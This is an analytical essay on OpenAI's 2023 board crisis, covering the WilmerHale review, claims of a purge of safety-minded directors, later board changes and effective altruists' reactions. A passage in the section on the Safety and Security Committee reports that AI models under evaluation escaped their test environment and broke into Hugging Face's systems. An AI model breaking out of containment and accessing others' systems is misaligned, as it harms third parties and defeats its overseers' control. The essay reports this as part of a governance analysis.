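Sutskever's opposition to the merger makes it less likely that the directors planned it before the firing, but does not rule that out. The others needed his vote to dismiss Altman, and he would have had good reason to withhold it if he had known a merger was coming. They could have hidden the plan from him and outvoted him later, three to one, but nobody has produced a message or witness showing that they did. When Eddy asked whether any director had heard from Anthropic that November, Sutskever said he had come across "speculation"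 but nothing definitive.

Microsoft was also improvising. By Saturday its lawyers were preparing a new company for Altman's team, which is very weak evidence that Microsoft had wanted him fired. Microsoft and the board were both looking for a way to keep OpenAI's researchers working under someone they trusted. A merger with Anthropic would have given those researchers somewhere to continue their work, so the talks are evidence against the idea that the directors simply wanted to shut OpenAI down.

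Toner's professional circle probably did influence the search for Altman's successor. Dario Amodei was an obvious candidate in some ways, since he had held a senior position at OpenAI and ran Anthropic, which built similar models. But The Information reported that he and his sister had left OpenAI over a disagreement about how to run an AI company, given how fast the technology was advancing and how dangerous it might become. Emmett Shear, whom the directors finally appointed, had also called for slower AI development. Once Murati was no longer available, the directors seem to have preferred people who took the dangers of AI seriously, and Toner may have been quicker than most to think of Anthropic because she knew and admired its work.

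## What the WilmerHale review examined and found

Lawyers from WilmerHale privately interviewed members of the board that had fired Altman, and OpenAI published a short summary of the results in March 2024. WilmerHale largely agreed with the directors about why they had fired him but criticised how they had done it. OpenAI published no finding on whether he had lied to the board.

### Who asked for it and who ran it

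Ronan Farrow says in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, an interview on The Verge's podcast Decoder, that the departing directors demanded the investigation. They had good reason to want one, because they were about to give up their seats without having published any examples of what they accused Altman of, and would then lose access to OpenAI's records. An outside law firm could review the screenshots, hear Altman's side and reach conclusions that did not depend on the directors' word.

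The new board controlled the inquiry, however, through a committee of two, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had both joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back. In an update OpenAI published on 8 December 2023, Taylor wrote that they had interviewed several leading law firms and picked Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. D'Angelo was not on the committee, which was sensible because the lawyers would be examining his vote.

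Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the settlement that the committee would eventually ask the board to endorse. If they had decided that Altman must go, they would also have risked another staff revolt. That decision would have had severe consequences for them, though this doesn't mean that they had made up their minds beforehand.

Outsiders had mixed expectations. James Park, who teaches corporate governance at UCLA, thought the investigation would help the new board make credible decisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023). Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor, said it "feels more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and employees. Both were speaking in December, before there were any results to judge. (The debacle in the title was a congressional hearing on antisemitism, for which WilmerHale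 had coached the presidents of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania. OpenAI announced that it had hired the firm three days later.)

### The findings on motive

The investigation took three months. According to OpenAI, WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted "dozens of interviews" with members of the previous board, their advisers, executives and other witnesses. OpenAI did not give the exact number of interviews or name the witnesses, and readers can't tell from the document count what the lawyers were looking for.

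OpenAI described WilmerHale's review as fairly wide, covering the firing itself, the management and governance issues people had raised with the old board, and further issues the lawyers came across. But OpenAI did not identify any of these issues in its summary, which omits ChatGPT's launch, the startup fund, the Deployment Safety Board and the opinion Altman attributed to McCauley.

WilmerHale found that a "breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman had led to the firing. It also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about "product safety or security, the pace of development", OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers and business partners. This counts heavily against the theory that the firing was an effective altruist coup, especially the finding about pace, because the usual accusation was that the directors thought Altman was moving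 too fast.

The lawyers also considered the announcement of 17 November, in which the board complained that Altman was "not consistently candid". They concluded that it "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". The Daily Beast's columnist had called the same complaint a flimsy pretext. WilmerHale's conclusion means that the directors gave their real reasons, though they could still have been wrong about Altman.

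WilmerHale also found that the directors had believed removing Altman would ease problems in the company's management, and had not expected it to destabilise the company. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were zealots who did not care whether OpenAI survived. Toner's remark that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission came only after the firing, when the executives were already warning of collapse.

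WilmerHale's findings on motive are only partly independent evidence for the trust explanation, because the lawyers must have relied in part on what the old directors told them. But the lawyers also had the documents, and their clients had little reason to make the old directors look sincere, because Taylor and Summers could have defended Altman's return more easily if the lawyers had decided that the complaint about candour was a pretext.

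The finding about safety deserves more caution, because OpenAI benefited from being able to tell customers that the board had not fired Altman over unsafe products. The incidents involving safety reviews could also have contributed to the firing without contradicting the finding. If a director objected that Altman had made a false statement about a review, WilmerHale could reasonably have classed the objection as a matter of trust. OpenAI's summary does not mention effective altruism, so it is unclear whether the lawyers asked how Toner's and McCauley's beliefs had affected their patience with him.

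The best-known finding in the directors' favour, that they acted in good faith, is not in the published summary. It comes from a call with reporters. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) quotes Taylor as saying on the call that the review had "concluded the board acted in good faith". Taylor had overseen the review and had no obvious reason to flatter the previous directors, so he was probably reporting its conclusion correctly. The finding means only that the directors sincerely believed they were acting in OpenAI's interests, and they could have believed this while making a serious mistake.

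### The findings on process

WilmerHale was much more critical of how the directors had acted. It found that they had carried out their decision on "an abridged timeframe," without first warning the people and companies it would affect most, making a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns.

Sutskever's and Toner's later testimony bore these criticisms out, and they support the governance-failure reading.

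OpenAI announced several reforms on the same day, including a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. It did not say that the old directors' complaints had prompted either one. A clearer policy on conflicts might have helped with the startup fund, and a hotline might have given the old board sources beyond the two unhappy executives it relied on.

### What "did not mandate removal" means

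WilmerHale found that the old board had "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The Japan Times (2024) reported that he "was cleared of any wrongdoing that would have mandated being fired". That is accurate, but it is a narrower finding than clearing him of all wrongdoing.

WilmerHale found that the directors were free either to fire Altman or to keep him. A finding that they did not have to fire him does not mean that the firing was unjustified. A board that discovers its chief executive has been stealing has practically no choice about what to do, but most dismissals are a matter of judgment. The directors of a football club, for example, may sack the manager after a bad season or allow another year, and no rule requires either decision.

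Schizer's standard also lets nonprofit directors dismiss a chief executive who, in their judgement, is not advancing the mission, even if the executive has committed no offence.

The finding about discretion doesn't vindicate the directors either. They had the four votes they needed to fire Altman, and it would have been surprising if WilmerHale had found that they lacked the power to do so.

The published words do not show that WilmerHale found no lies. They would also fit a finding that Altman had misled the directors about minor things, that he had misled them about something serious but deserved another chance, or that the evidence was too thin to say. OpenAI published no rule that lying to the board requires dismissal, and sensible people have rejected such a rule. Murati, for instance, testified that Altman had told her something untrue about a safety review, and she still wanted him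 back.

In his memo, Sutskever blamed Altman's lying for a loss of trust and productivity, according to Fortune. WilmerHale agreed that trust had been lost, but OpenAI did not say whether Altman's lying was the cause, which was the main point in dispute.

The board went further than its lawyers. "We have unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI," Taylor said, and Altman regained his seat on the board. This was the new board's own judgement, though people often attribute it to WilmerHale. Because the decision was unanimous, D'Angelo must have agreed, although he had voted to fire Altman less than four months earlier. He may have changed his mind about Altman, or he may have accepted that a second dismissal would be ruinous.

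Altman told reporters he was "pleased this whole thing is over" and complained of "people with an agenda" who had leaked information to harm OpenAI. He also apologised for a dispute with a former director, presumably Toner, saying he could have handled it "with more grace and care", according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*.

### The missing report

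In April 2026 Farrow and Marantz reported in The New Yorker that WilmerHale's lawyers had given their results orally and that no written report existed. For two years most people had assumed that there was a written report and that OpenAI was keeping it secret. OODA Loop wrote in March 2024 that the lawyers had submitted "their report", and PYMNTS wrote during the Musk lawsuit that OpenAI "has not made the report public".

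OpenAI's announcement fits this account. It said that WilmerHale had briefed Taylor and Summers's committee, formally the Special Committee, "several times" and that the committee was releasing "a summary of findings". It did not mention a written report.

Six people close to the inquiry told The New Yorker that it seemed designed to limit transparency. The magazine also reported that the inquiry had looked mainly for clear crimes. If so, we can learn very little from the finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", because the directors had not accused him of a crime. Reid Hoffman had applied a similar test when he asked around after the firing.

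Farrow and Marantz's investigation shows what such a test might miss. In *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a WNYC Studios radio interview, Farrow's most trivial example was that Altman had apparently told colleagues he was a champion table tennis player, and then turned out to be one of the worst in the office. (Altman said this was probably a joke.) A lawyer looking for crimes would rightly ignore that story, but a director deciding how far to believe the chief executive might take it into account, particularly after hearing several more serious ones.

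The lawyers and Taylor replied that the review had been independent and thorough. The scope OpenAI published partly supports them, since it covered management and governance as well as possible crimes. So do the findings that were awkward for Altman. A firm that only wanted to please him could have criticised the old board's haste without also endorsing its account of why it fired him.

Secrecy is not unusual in such work. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told Bloomberg Law that boards like to use law firms because attorney-client privilege protects what the firms uncover from disclosure. He said publishing the findings is generally not in a company's interest. An oral briefing is even safer because there is no document to leak.

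That is a good defence of an ordinary company, but OpenAI was controlled by a charity that claimed a duty to humanity, and it had a very public dispute to settle. Park had warned in December 2023 that if OpenAI was secretive, it would "seem like they have something to hide." Companies sometimes publish such work. Another law firm, Covington & Burling, published a civil rights audit of Starbucks after accusations of racial bias. OpenAI could have named the incidents that WilmerHale examined and given a conclusion on each, without identifying the employees who had complained.

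People also dispute which directors heard the results. OpenAI mentioned briefings only for the Special Committee, which then made its recommendation to the full board. It did not make clear whether the lawyers ever briefed D'Angelo or the three directors elected that day. There was no written report to read later, so any director who missed the briefings had to rely on what Taylor and Summers remembered and chose to pass on. The old board had complained of much the same problem, having to judge Altman's conduct from someone else's account.

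### The review in court

The missing report became an issue again before the trial, when Musk's lawyers asked the judge to keep WilmerHale's findings from the jury, according to PYMNTS. They argued that OpenAI planned to present a one-sided summary of the findings. They also objected that OpenAI was using privilege selectively, because it could tell jurors that Altman's conduct had not required his removal while refusing to disclose the evidence behind that conclusion.

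Judge Gonzalez Rogers only partly granted Musk's request to exclude the investigation and left room for some testimony about it, although Atkins (2026), in *Ketamine, WilmerHale Probe Off Limits In Musk-OpenAI Trial*, reported that she had excluded it. The ruling may also have disadvantaged Musk, since the finding that the board had given its real reasons for firing Altman would have helped his lawyers.

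The jurors therefore had to judge Altman's honesty mainly from the witnesses themselves, though their verdict turned only on timing.

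## Whether safety-minded directors were purged

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, the directors most closely associated with AI safety, lost their board seats in the settlement that brought Altman back. D'Angelo, who had also voted to fire Altman but had no comparable background, kept his. People who call this a purge think Altman's side used the settlement to get rid of the directors who cared about safety.

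People who say safety-minded directors were purged may be making a claim about why those directors had to leave, or about how the board changed without them. The best evidence of motive comes from the negotiations of November 2023. The effect on the board is easier to judge from who has joined it since, what powers the directors hold and how they have used them.

### Choosing the new board

Altman refused to return under the board that had fired him. In a series of tense calls, he demanded that the directors who had moved against him resign, Farrow and Marantz reported in The New Yorker. He told the magazine he had not wanted to "pick up the pieces of their mess" while under suspicion himself.

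Altman also had a say in who replaced them. During the talks he texted Nadella a proposal for "bret, larry summers, adam as the board and me as ceo", with Bret Taylor handling the investigation. OpenAI announced those three as the new board, and Taylor and Summers ran the investigation together. When the old board considered Taylor for a seat, McCauley had worried about his deference to Altman.

The text shows that Altman had influence, but not that he picked the board alone. He began it with "would you do this", so he may have been asking Nadella about a compromise that D'Angelo or someone else had suggested. Investors had also put Taylor on a list of possible directors, and OpenAI's employees had named him in their letter. The employees had also named Will Hurd, who did not get a seat. Neither did Brian Chesky, the Airbnb chief executive who was helping with Altman's campaign, although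 The Wall Street Journal reported that he had been considered. Microsoft wanted a seat but got only a nonvoting observer.

At the trial in May 2026, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said Nadella had been "instrumental" in Altman's return and the choice of directors (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said Microsoft had been trying to stabilise OpenAI. Altman's text partly supports Toberoff's claim, because it shows Altman consulting OpenAI's largest investor about who should oversee him. OpenAI had set up its nonprofit board to keep investors out of such decisions.

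### What the departing directors got in return

Nobody could outvote the three directors who still opposed Altman, but they gave way because they thought OpenAI was about to collapse. Toner described the options as "Control Z", the keyboard shortcut for undo, or "the company falls apart".

The directors were under severe pressure but could still set terms. They demanded the investigation and pressed for a new board independent enough to oversee it. According to The New Yorker, Altman had resisted any investigation and told two people that simply having one might make him look guilty, which he denies. He and Brockman also had to stay off the board at first. Altman rejoined within four months, but Brockman was still not a director in September 2026.

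That makes the outcome a settlement, though a lopsided one. Of the four directors who fired Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat, and he was the one least associated with safety. This counts against the view that safety had nothing to do with the outcome, but there are more ordinary explanations. Sutskever had changed sides and might have expected to stay, but the first new board included no OpenAI employees. D'Angelo had been negotiating with Altman, and was already on the list that Altman sent Nadella.

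Altman also had an obvious reason to want the others gone, since they had fired him. A chief executive in any industry would probably have made the same demand. His reported belief that people too worried about safety had taken over the board may have made him more determined. But nobody has produced a message in which he or an investor asked for a director's removal because of her views on AI. The evidence fits a chief executive removing his opponents much better than a campaign against people who worried about safety.

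### Who has joined since

OpenAI's investors and customers could find the new directors reassuring. When the company added three more in March 2024, Palazzolo wrote in *What To Make of OpenAI's New Board; The Startup Tackling Karpathy's Vision* that the board had "shed its origins as a quirky group of academics and techies" with ties to movements like effective altruism. Sue Yoon, a former director, told The New Yorker that the old board consisted of "J.V. people who've never done anything" (J.V., or junior varsity, is an American school's second team). This was unfair to Sutskever and D'Angelo, but the new directors had far more experience of running and overseeing large organisations.

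| Date | Change | Background of new directors |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bret Taylor and Larry Summers join D'Angelo; the rest of the old board is out | Technology executive; economist and former US treasury secretary |
| March 2024 | Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo join; Altman returns | Physician who ran the Gates Foundation; former general counsel of Sony; chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart |
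| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone joins | Retired general who led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command |
| August 2024 | Zico Kolter joins | Professor of machine learning who works on AI safety |
| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi joins | Infrastructure investor |
| 2025 | Simo leaves the board to become an OpenAI executive | |
| November 2025 | Summers resigns | |
| July 2026 | David Vélez and Robin Vince join | Chief executives of the banks Nubank and BNY |
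| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins the nonprofit's board | AI alignment researcher |

For more than eight months after the settlement, the board had no specialist in AI safety. Nakasone, the first director with a related background, was an expert in cybersecurity, which is a different problem from making AI models behave as people intend.

Kolter's arrival in August 2024 filled much of the gap. OpenAI said his research at Carnegie Mellon University covered alignment and automated ways of testing how robust AI models are. Toner's expertise was in policy and strategy, so Kolter was arguably better qualified to judge whether a model had passed its tests.

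Only two of the eleven newcomers in the table, Kolter and Christiano, specialise in AI safety. Most of the others come from business or finance. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that the latest of these, Vélez and Vince, joined while OpenAI was considering a stock market listing. Their banks are also OpenAI customers, and OpenAI profiles them on its website. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, warned that these customer relationships may create conflicts of interest.

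Christiano's appointment is the hardest to reconcile with a lasting purge. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, and his past ties to Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky were at least as close as many of those that commentators held against Toner. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years.

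OpenAI may have had its reputation in mind when it appointed Christiano, because it had disclosed a serious safety incident seven weeks earlier. But if the company's leaders had wanted to keep people with his views away from the board, they could have chosen an expert with less alarming views. The appointment came almost three years after the firing, so it is weak evidence of what Altman wanted in 2023.

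### The Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024 OpenAI created a board committee to oversee safety and security. Altman was one of its first members, so he was helping to supervise his own company's releases. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee under Kolter, and Altman left. The Verge's report, *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, noted that every member also sat on OpenAI's main board, so it was unclear how independent the committee could be.

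The committee has considerable formal powers. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed during its restructuring, confirmed that the committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. In it, OpenAI also promised the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On such questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

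Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and is entitled to any safety information its directors receive. These powers address the old directors' complaint that they depended on Altman for information about safety reviews. Kolter still depends on employees to pass on accurate information, but he should have less need to take Altman's word for it.

Carroll Wainwright, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that such arrangements would hold. Wainwright told The New Yorker that Altman "sets up structures that, on paper, constrain him in the future" and then does away with them when they would limit him. One test of this is whether the committee has ever stopped Altman's managers from doing what they wanted.

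Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested the delay of a model twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said management had not pushed back. This partly answers Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in October 2025 because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). But Kolter did not say which models the committee had delayed, for how long or why. Managers may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because its requests cause them little trouble.

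A harder test came with the incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which AI models under evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. Not For Private Gain found earlier warning signs, including a server crash that the models caused on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

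Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone had told the committee about those signs. Halting releases would not have helped, because the models were still in testing, but the committee's responsibilities also include how OpenAI develops them. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have staff of their own for this work. If they rely entirely on the company to tell them about problems, they may be in much the same position as the old directors.

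### One board or two

Since the October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit (now the OpenAI Foundation) and the company it controls have had separate boards, but almost all the same people sit on both. At first Kolter was the only exception. OpenAI said the overlap would prevent "fragmented governance" and keep the mission and commercial success together.

The nonprofit's directors are supposed to remove company directors who neglect the mission, but they would mostly be removing themselves. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser, made this objection in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, but still counted the safety committee's powers as a "silver lining".

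OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a second director would sit only on the nonprofit's board within a year. Christiano seems to meet that promise. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's. (California's agreement refers to a "current" nonprofit director, so a strict reader could argue that someone already on the board should have given up a company seat. Delaware's version, in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), requires only that two directors stay off the company's board.)

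The two directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board are also the two AI safety specialists. They therefore don't have to weigh safety against shareholders' interests, but they also can't vote when the company's board decides on budgets, executives or a stock market listing.

### The staff who left in 2024

People who believe in a purge often point to the safety researchers who left OpenAI the following year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, resigned in May, and OpenAI dissolved the team. John Schulman, a co-founder who worked on alignment, left for Anthropic in August. Miles Brundage left in October, and OpenAI broke up the AGI readiness team he had led. Kokotajlo told Fortune that the number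 of people working on the long-term risks of AGI had fallen from about 30 to 16.

These departures are better evidence about working conditions at OpenAI than about how Altman chose a board. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", but he dated this to "the past years", so he thought the trouble had begun before the firing. Four people who worked on or closely with his team told The New Yorker that the team got 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, not the fifth that the company had promised. When Leike complained, Murati told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic. Researchers also complained that OpenAI reserved better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes.

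Most of these people also chose to leave. Kokotajlo described colleagues giving up one by one rather than leaving in an organised exodus. The loss of sympathetic directors may have contributed, since Leike had once taken his complaints to the board, but he has not named that as his reason.

OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024, reportedly for leaking information. Aschenbrenner, who was on the Superalignment team, said he had only shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for feedback. He also said OpenAI had earlier reprimanded him for sending directors a memo about poor security. OpenAI denied that it fired him over his security concerns. His case looks more like a purge than the resignations do, but he and OpenAI disagree about why he was fired.

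It is also hard to know how many others left unhappy. In its exit agreements until May 2024, OpenAI threatened to take away shares that departing employees had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. People who kept quiet after leaving may have been protecting their money.

Safety work did not disappear, however. Kolter testified that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety, and that other teams had taken over some of the research from the groups it dissolved, according to Lopatto and Field. In February 2026 OpenAI hired its head of preparedness, who prepares for severe risks from AI, from Anthropic, as TechCrunch reported. (The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, but OpenAI said that the team remained, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.)

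The accusation returned in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) covers the company's response. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter addressed partly to Kolter's committee, the three warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. But they also wrote that, until that month, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and they noted that 394 employees had signed a petition on pacing AI development. If they are right, the departures of 2023 and 2024 had not silenced people at OpenAI who worried about safety.

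### What the board lost

"Purge" is therefore a poor description of the motive, and it describes the effect on the board's safety expertise only from November 2023 until Kolter joined. During that period, no director specialised in the dangers that OpenAI had promised to guard against. The board has since gained two specialists and a committee with formal powers to stop a release, which the old directors did not have.

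The more lasting change was the loss of directors willing to dismiss Altman. Taylor and Summers joined under a settlement that reinstated him as chief executive, and the board they built appointed the later directors. Dismissing him also now takes a larger majority. Some current directors have doubts, and one told The New Yorker that questions about the WilmerHale review might create "a need for another investigation", but there is no public sign that they have begun one.

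## What effective altruists concluded about the crisis

Effective altruists never agreed on what had gone wrong at OpenAI, and some doubted that anything had. They argued about it in forum threads and essays, often under pseudonyms. Some defended the directors, while others thought the movement should never have sought influence over OpenAI.

### The first days on the EA Forum

On the day of the firing, a user called Larks posted OpenAI's announcement on the movement's online forum in a thread titled *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*. People there asked much the same questions as everyone else. Jackson Wagner wondered whether the directors most sympathetic to effective altruism had acted to bring in more cautious leadership, or whether the firing was a disaster that would put someone more interested in money in charge. The commenters evidently knew nothing of a plan, although a few people could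 have kept one secret.

The next day SiebeRozendal pointed out Toner's and McCauley's ties to the movement, and Lorenzo Buonanno added that D'Angelo had spent years at Facebook with Moskovitz. A user called JWS replied that the ties would be "critically important" if the board had acted over safety and not because Altman had deceived it. JWS also warned that Silicon Valley, once one of the friendliest places for effective altruists, might turn hostile. By Sunday morning people were sharing these comments on Twitter. Effective altruists had been frank about the directors' connections, which probably helped the accusation against them spread.

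Many effective altruists also assumed, as their accusers did, that the board had fired Altman over safety. JWS thought safety seemed the most likely reason, but found it strange that the board hadn't said so. Another user, andrewpei, wrote that if the directors had removed Altman for taking the company in an unsafe direction, "then I'm glad they did this". When Shear denied on Monday that the board had removed Altman over a disagreement about safety, Sharmake wrote that this "demolishes my previous theory". Some effective altruists later complained, rightly, that outsiders had jumped to conclusions, but people on their own forum had also assumed that safety was the reason.

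Two participants came closer to what the directors later said. Ben Chancey suggested on Saturday that Altman might have been dishonest about safety commitments, in which case both explanations could be true. Lukas_Gloor imagined Altman placating worried colleagues with promises of precautions that never came, and predicted that the board would struggle to convince outsiders because Altman could always say he had planned to act later. Toner made a similar complaint in 2024, when she said Altman had an innocent explanation for every incident.

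None of this evidence comes from a survey of effective altruists. People who comment on a forum during a crisis are unusually interested in it, and effective altruists who work on malaria or farm animals may have had no opinion. Votes are not much better evidence, because readers may vote for a comment they find interesting whether or not they believe it. One of the highest-scoring comments in the thread, with 52 points, was a copy of an anonymous Reddit post whose writer claimed to be close to the events and blamed the launch of OpenAI's GPT store. Chris Leong doubted that the writer was genuine, in a reply that got 15 points.

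### Right about Altman, but silent

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, gave the fullest defence of the directors. Gwern discussed the leaks as they emerged in comments on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Facts from a Weekend* on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk whose readers overlap heavily with effective altruists.

When The New York Times reported on 21 November that Altman had tried to get Toner off the board, Gwern wrote that this "explains everything". Neither side had been able to appoint new directors, and without Toner, Altman could have filled the empty seats with people he chose. In Gwern's account, Altman was the one attempting a coup, and the directors fired him to stop it.

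A reader objected that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were only three of the six directors, so Toner was safe in any vote. Gwern answered that Altman was using her paper as a pretext to press her to leave quietly, and would never have let it come to a vote because that would have been an open admission that the directors were fighting each other. This fits the reports that Altman approached directors one at a time, but it does not fully answer the reader's question about why the directors acted so abruptly.

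Gwern's explanation also seems too simple. Gwern thought Sutskever had turned against Altman about two days before the firing, after seeing executives discuss how to distance OpenAI from effective altruism. But Sutskever later testified that he had been considering removing Altman for much longer, so the quarrel over Toner may have hastened the firing but wasn't why he first wanted it.

In December 2023 Time reported that senior OpenAI leaders had complained to the board about Altman. Gwern thought this greatly undermined the view that the board was incompetent, because the complaints gave the directors good reason to expect the executives' support. Gwern also wondered whether Murati had been one of the complainants. That was a good guess, but although it excuses the directors' trust in her, it doesn't excuse their lack of preparation.

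The directors' silence baffled even people who believed them. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post had the impression that public opinion visibly shifted whenever a plausible story about the firing came out, and thought confirmation from the board "would have been huge".

Effective altruists resumed the argument in March 2024, when OpenAI announced Altman's return to the board, in the forum thread *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*. One participant called the board's lack of communication an "own goal" and considered the possible excuses for it. Boards often say little when a chief executive leaves, but usually both sides have agreed to the departure and want to save face. The participant argued that a board that dismisses someone suddenly needs to have its reasons ready. If the directors had been protecting a dangerous technical secret, they could have said so without revealing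 it, and OpenAI's staff would have understood. If they had been trading their silence for something, they seemed to have got nothing in return.

The last of these points is a little unfair, because the directors did win some concessions in the settlement. But it is hard to see how silence helped them. The participant had also talked to a couple of OpenAI employees and was fairly convinced that their frustration at hearing no reasons was sincere. The participant thought the directors were most likely out of their depth and kept following legal advice to say nothing. Another participant called the result "staggering incompetency" and thought both the directors and effective altruism had lost their legitimacy because of it.

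### Naive about power

Some effective altruists thought the directors had overestimated their own power. On 19 November titotal wrote on the EA Forum that they had "taken a shot without any ammunition" and had not realised that the other side could retaliate. The directors seemed to think they could ignore customs such as telling partners about big decisions, titotal wrote, but "often norms and customs happen for a reason". Fermi–Dirac Distribution thought the directors had failed to look even two steps ahead. Traders on a prediction market already put the chance of Altman's return at 50%, and the chance that he would start another AI company at 38%.

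Greg_Colbourn replied that a new company might still be worth it, because Altman would need time to build one. He wrote that a delay of a few months "could be critically important if AGI is imminent", since governments might regulate in the meantime. No director is known to have reasoned this way, but at least one person on the forum would have accepted serious damage to OpenAI for a short delay, which is what the movement's critics suspected of the board.

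Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, blamed the board's weak position more than the board itself. DailyAI quoted him as saying, "On paper, the board had the power, that's how Sam Altman presented it." In practice, he thought, much of the power seemed to lie with Altman, the employees and Microsoft. If Ord is right, part of the directors' mistake was believing what OpenAI had told everyone about its structure.

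Gwern had a related answer to people who thought the board should have been wary of Altman all along. Altman had set up OpenAI's legal structure, staff and board, and had given the directors the power to dismiss him, at considerable personal sacrifice. Gwern thought he did this sincerely. On Gwern's account, Altman changed his mind only when OpenAI became far more successful than anyone had expected, and then believed just as sincerely that the mission required him to be in full control. The directors therefore had little reason to distrust him until late, and by then they needed to act quickly. This interpretation is sympathetic to both sides, but it depends on a guess about Altman's state of mind, and Toner has said that Altman had been misleading the board for years.

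Garrison Lovely rejected most of the blame directed at effective altruism, but he agreed with critics about the importance of experience. In his Obsolete essay, he wrote that the movement would benefit from more respect for experience and more contact with the wider world. He also thought effective altruists put too much faith in exceptional individuals. They celebrate people such as Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who probably prevented a nuclear war by overriding a false alarm, and Norman Borlaug, whose improved crops helped feed billions. A movement has to judge character perfectly if it gives its heroes unchecked power, but strong institutions can protect it when it misjudges some people.

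But OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to be such an institution, and it could not withstand a charismatic founder backed by a company worth nearly $3 trillion. Lovely concluded that ambitious reformers also need to study who controls money and other resources, a subject effective altruists had historically neglected. That seems a better lesson than one about inexperience alone, since not all of the directors who lost were inexperienced.

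### Blamed for someone else's decision

By spring 2024, some effective altruists blamed poor public relations for the belief that the firing was an EA coup. A participant in the March 2024 thread wrote that it had not been an attempted coup by people worried about the far future, but that this was many people's "cached explanation", meaning one they repeated without reconsidering it. The participant blamed the movement for explaining itself badly. Better communication might have helped, but the directors' silence and the efforts of Altman's allies would have worked against it.

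Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger whom many effective altruists read, instead defended the movement's record in *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, published in late November 2023. He complained that critics thought the movement had done nothing except endorse Bankman-Fried and "bungle the recent OpenAI corporate coup". He answered with a list of its achievements, chiefly saving about 200,000 lives, mostly from malaria. He estimated that effective altruist charities were saving about 50,000 lives a year, which is more than the United States would save by ending gun violence, curing AIDS and melanoma, and preventing an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001.

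Alexander thought the movement's failures were minor compared with this. He wrote that effective altruists had been part of a board that fired its chief executive and then "backpedaled after he threatened to destroy the company". He called this bad, but doubted that it and the FTX scandal together cancelled out "the effect of saving one life". The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who judges all of effective altruism by the OpenAI episode, but it does not address whether the directors were right to fire Altman, which Alexander hardly discussed.

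Alexander, one of effective altruism's most prominent defenders, also made it harder for others in the movement to disown the decision. He listed two seats on OpenAI's board and "majority control of OpenAI for one wild weekend" among the movement's achievements. The claim of majority control was partly a joke, and it is wrong unless D'Angelo or Sutskever counts as an effective altruist. In a footnote, Alexander admitted he did not know how to count D'Angelo, who had never identified with the movement.

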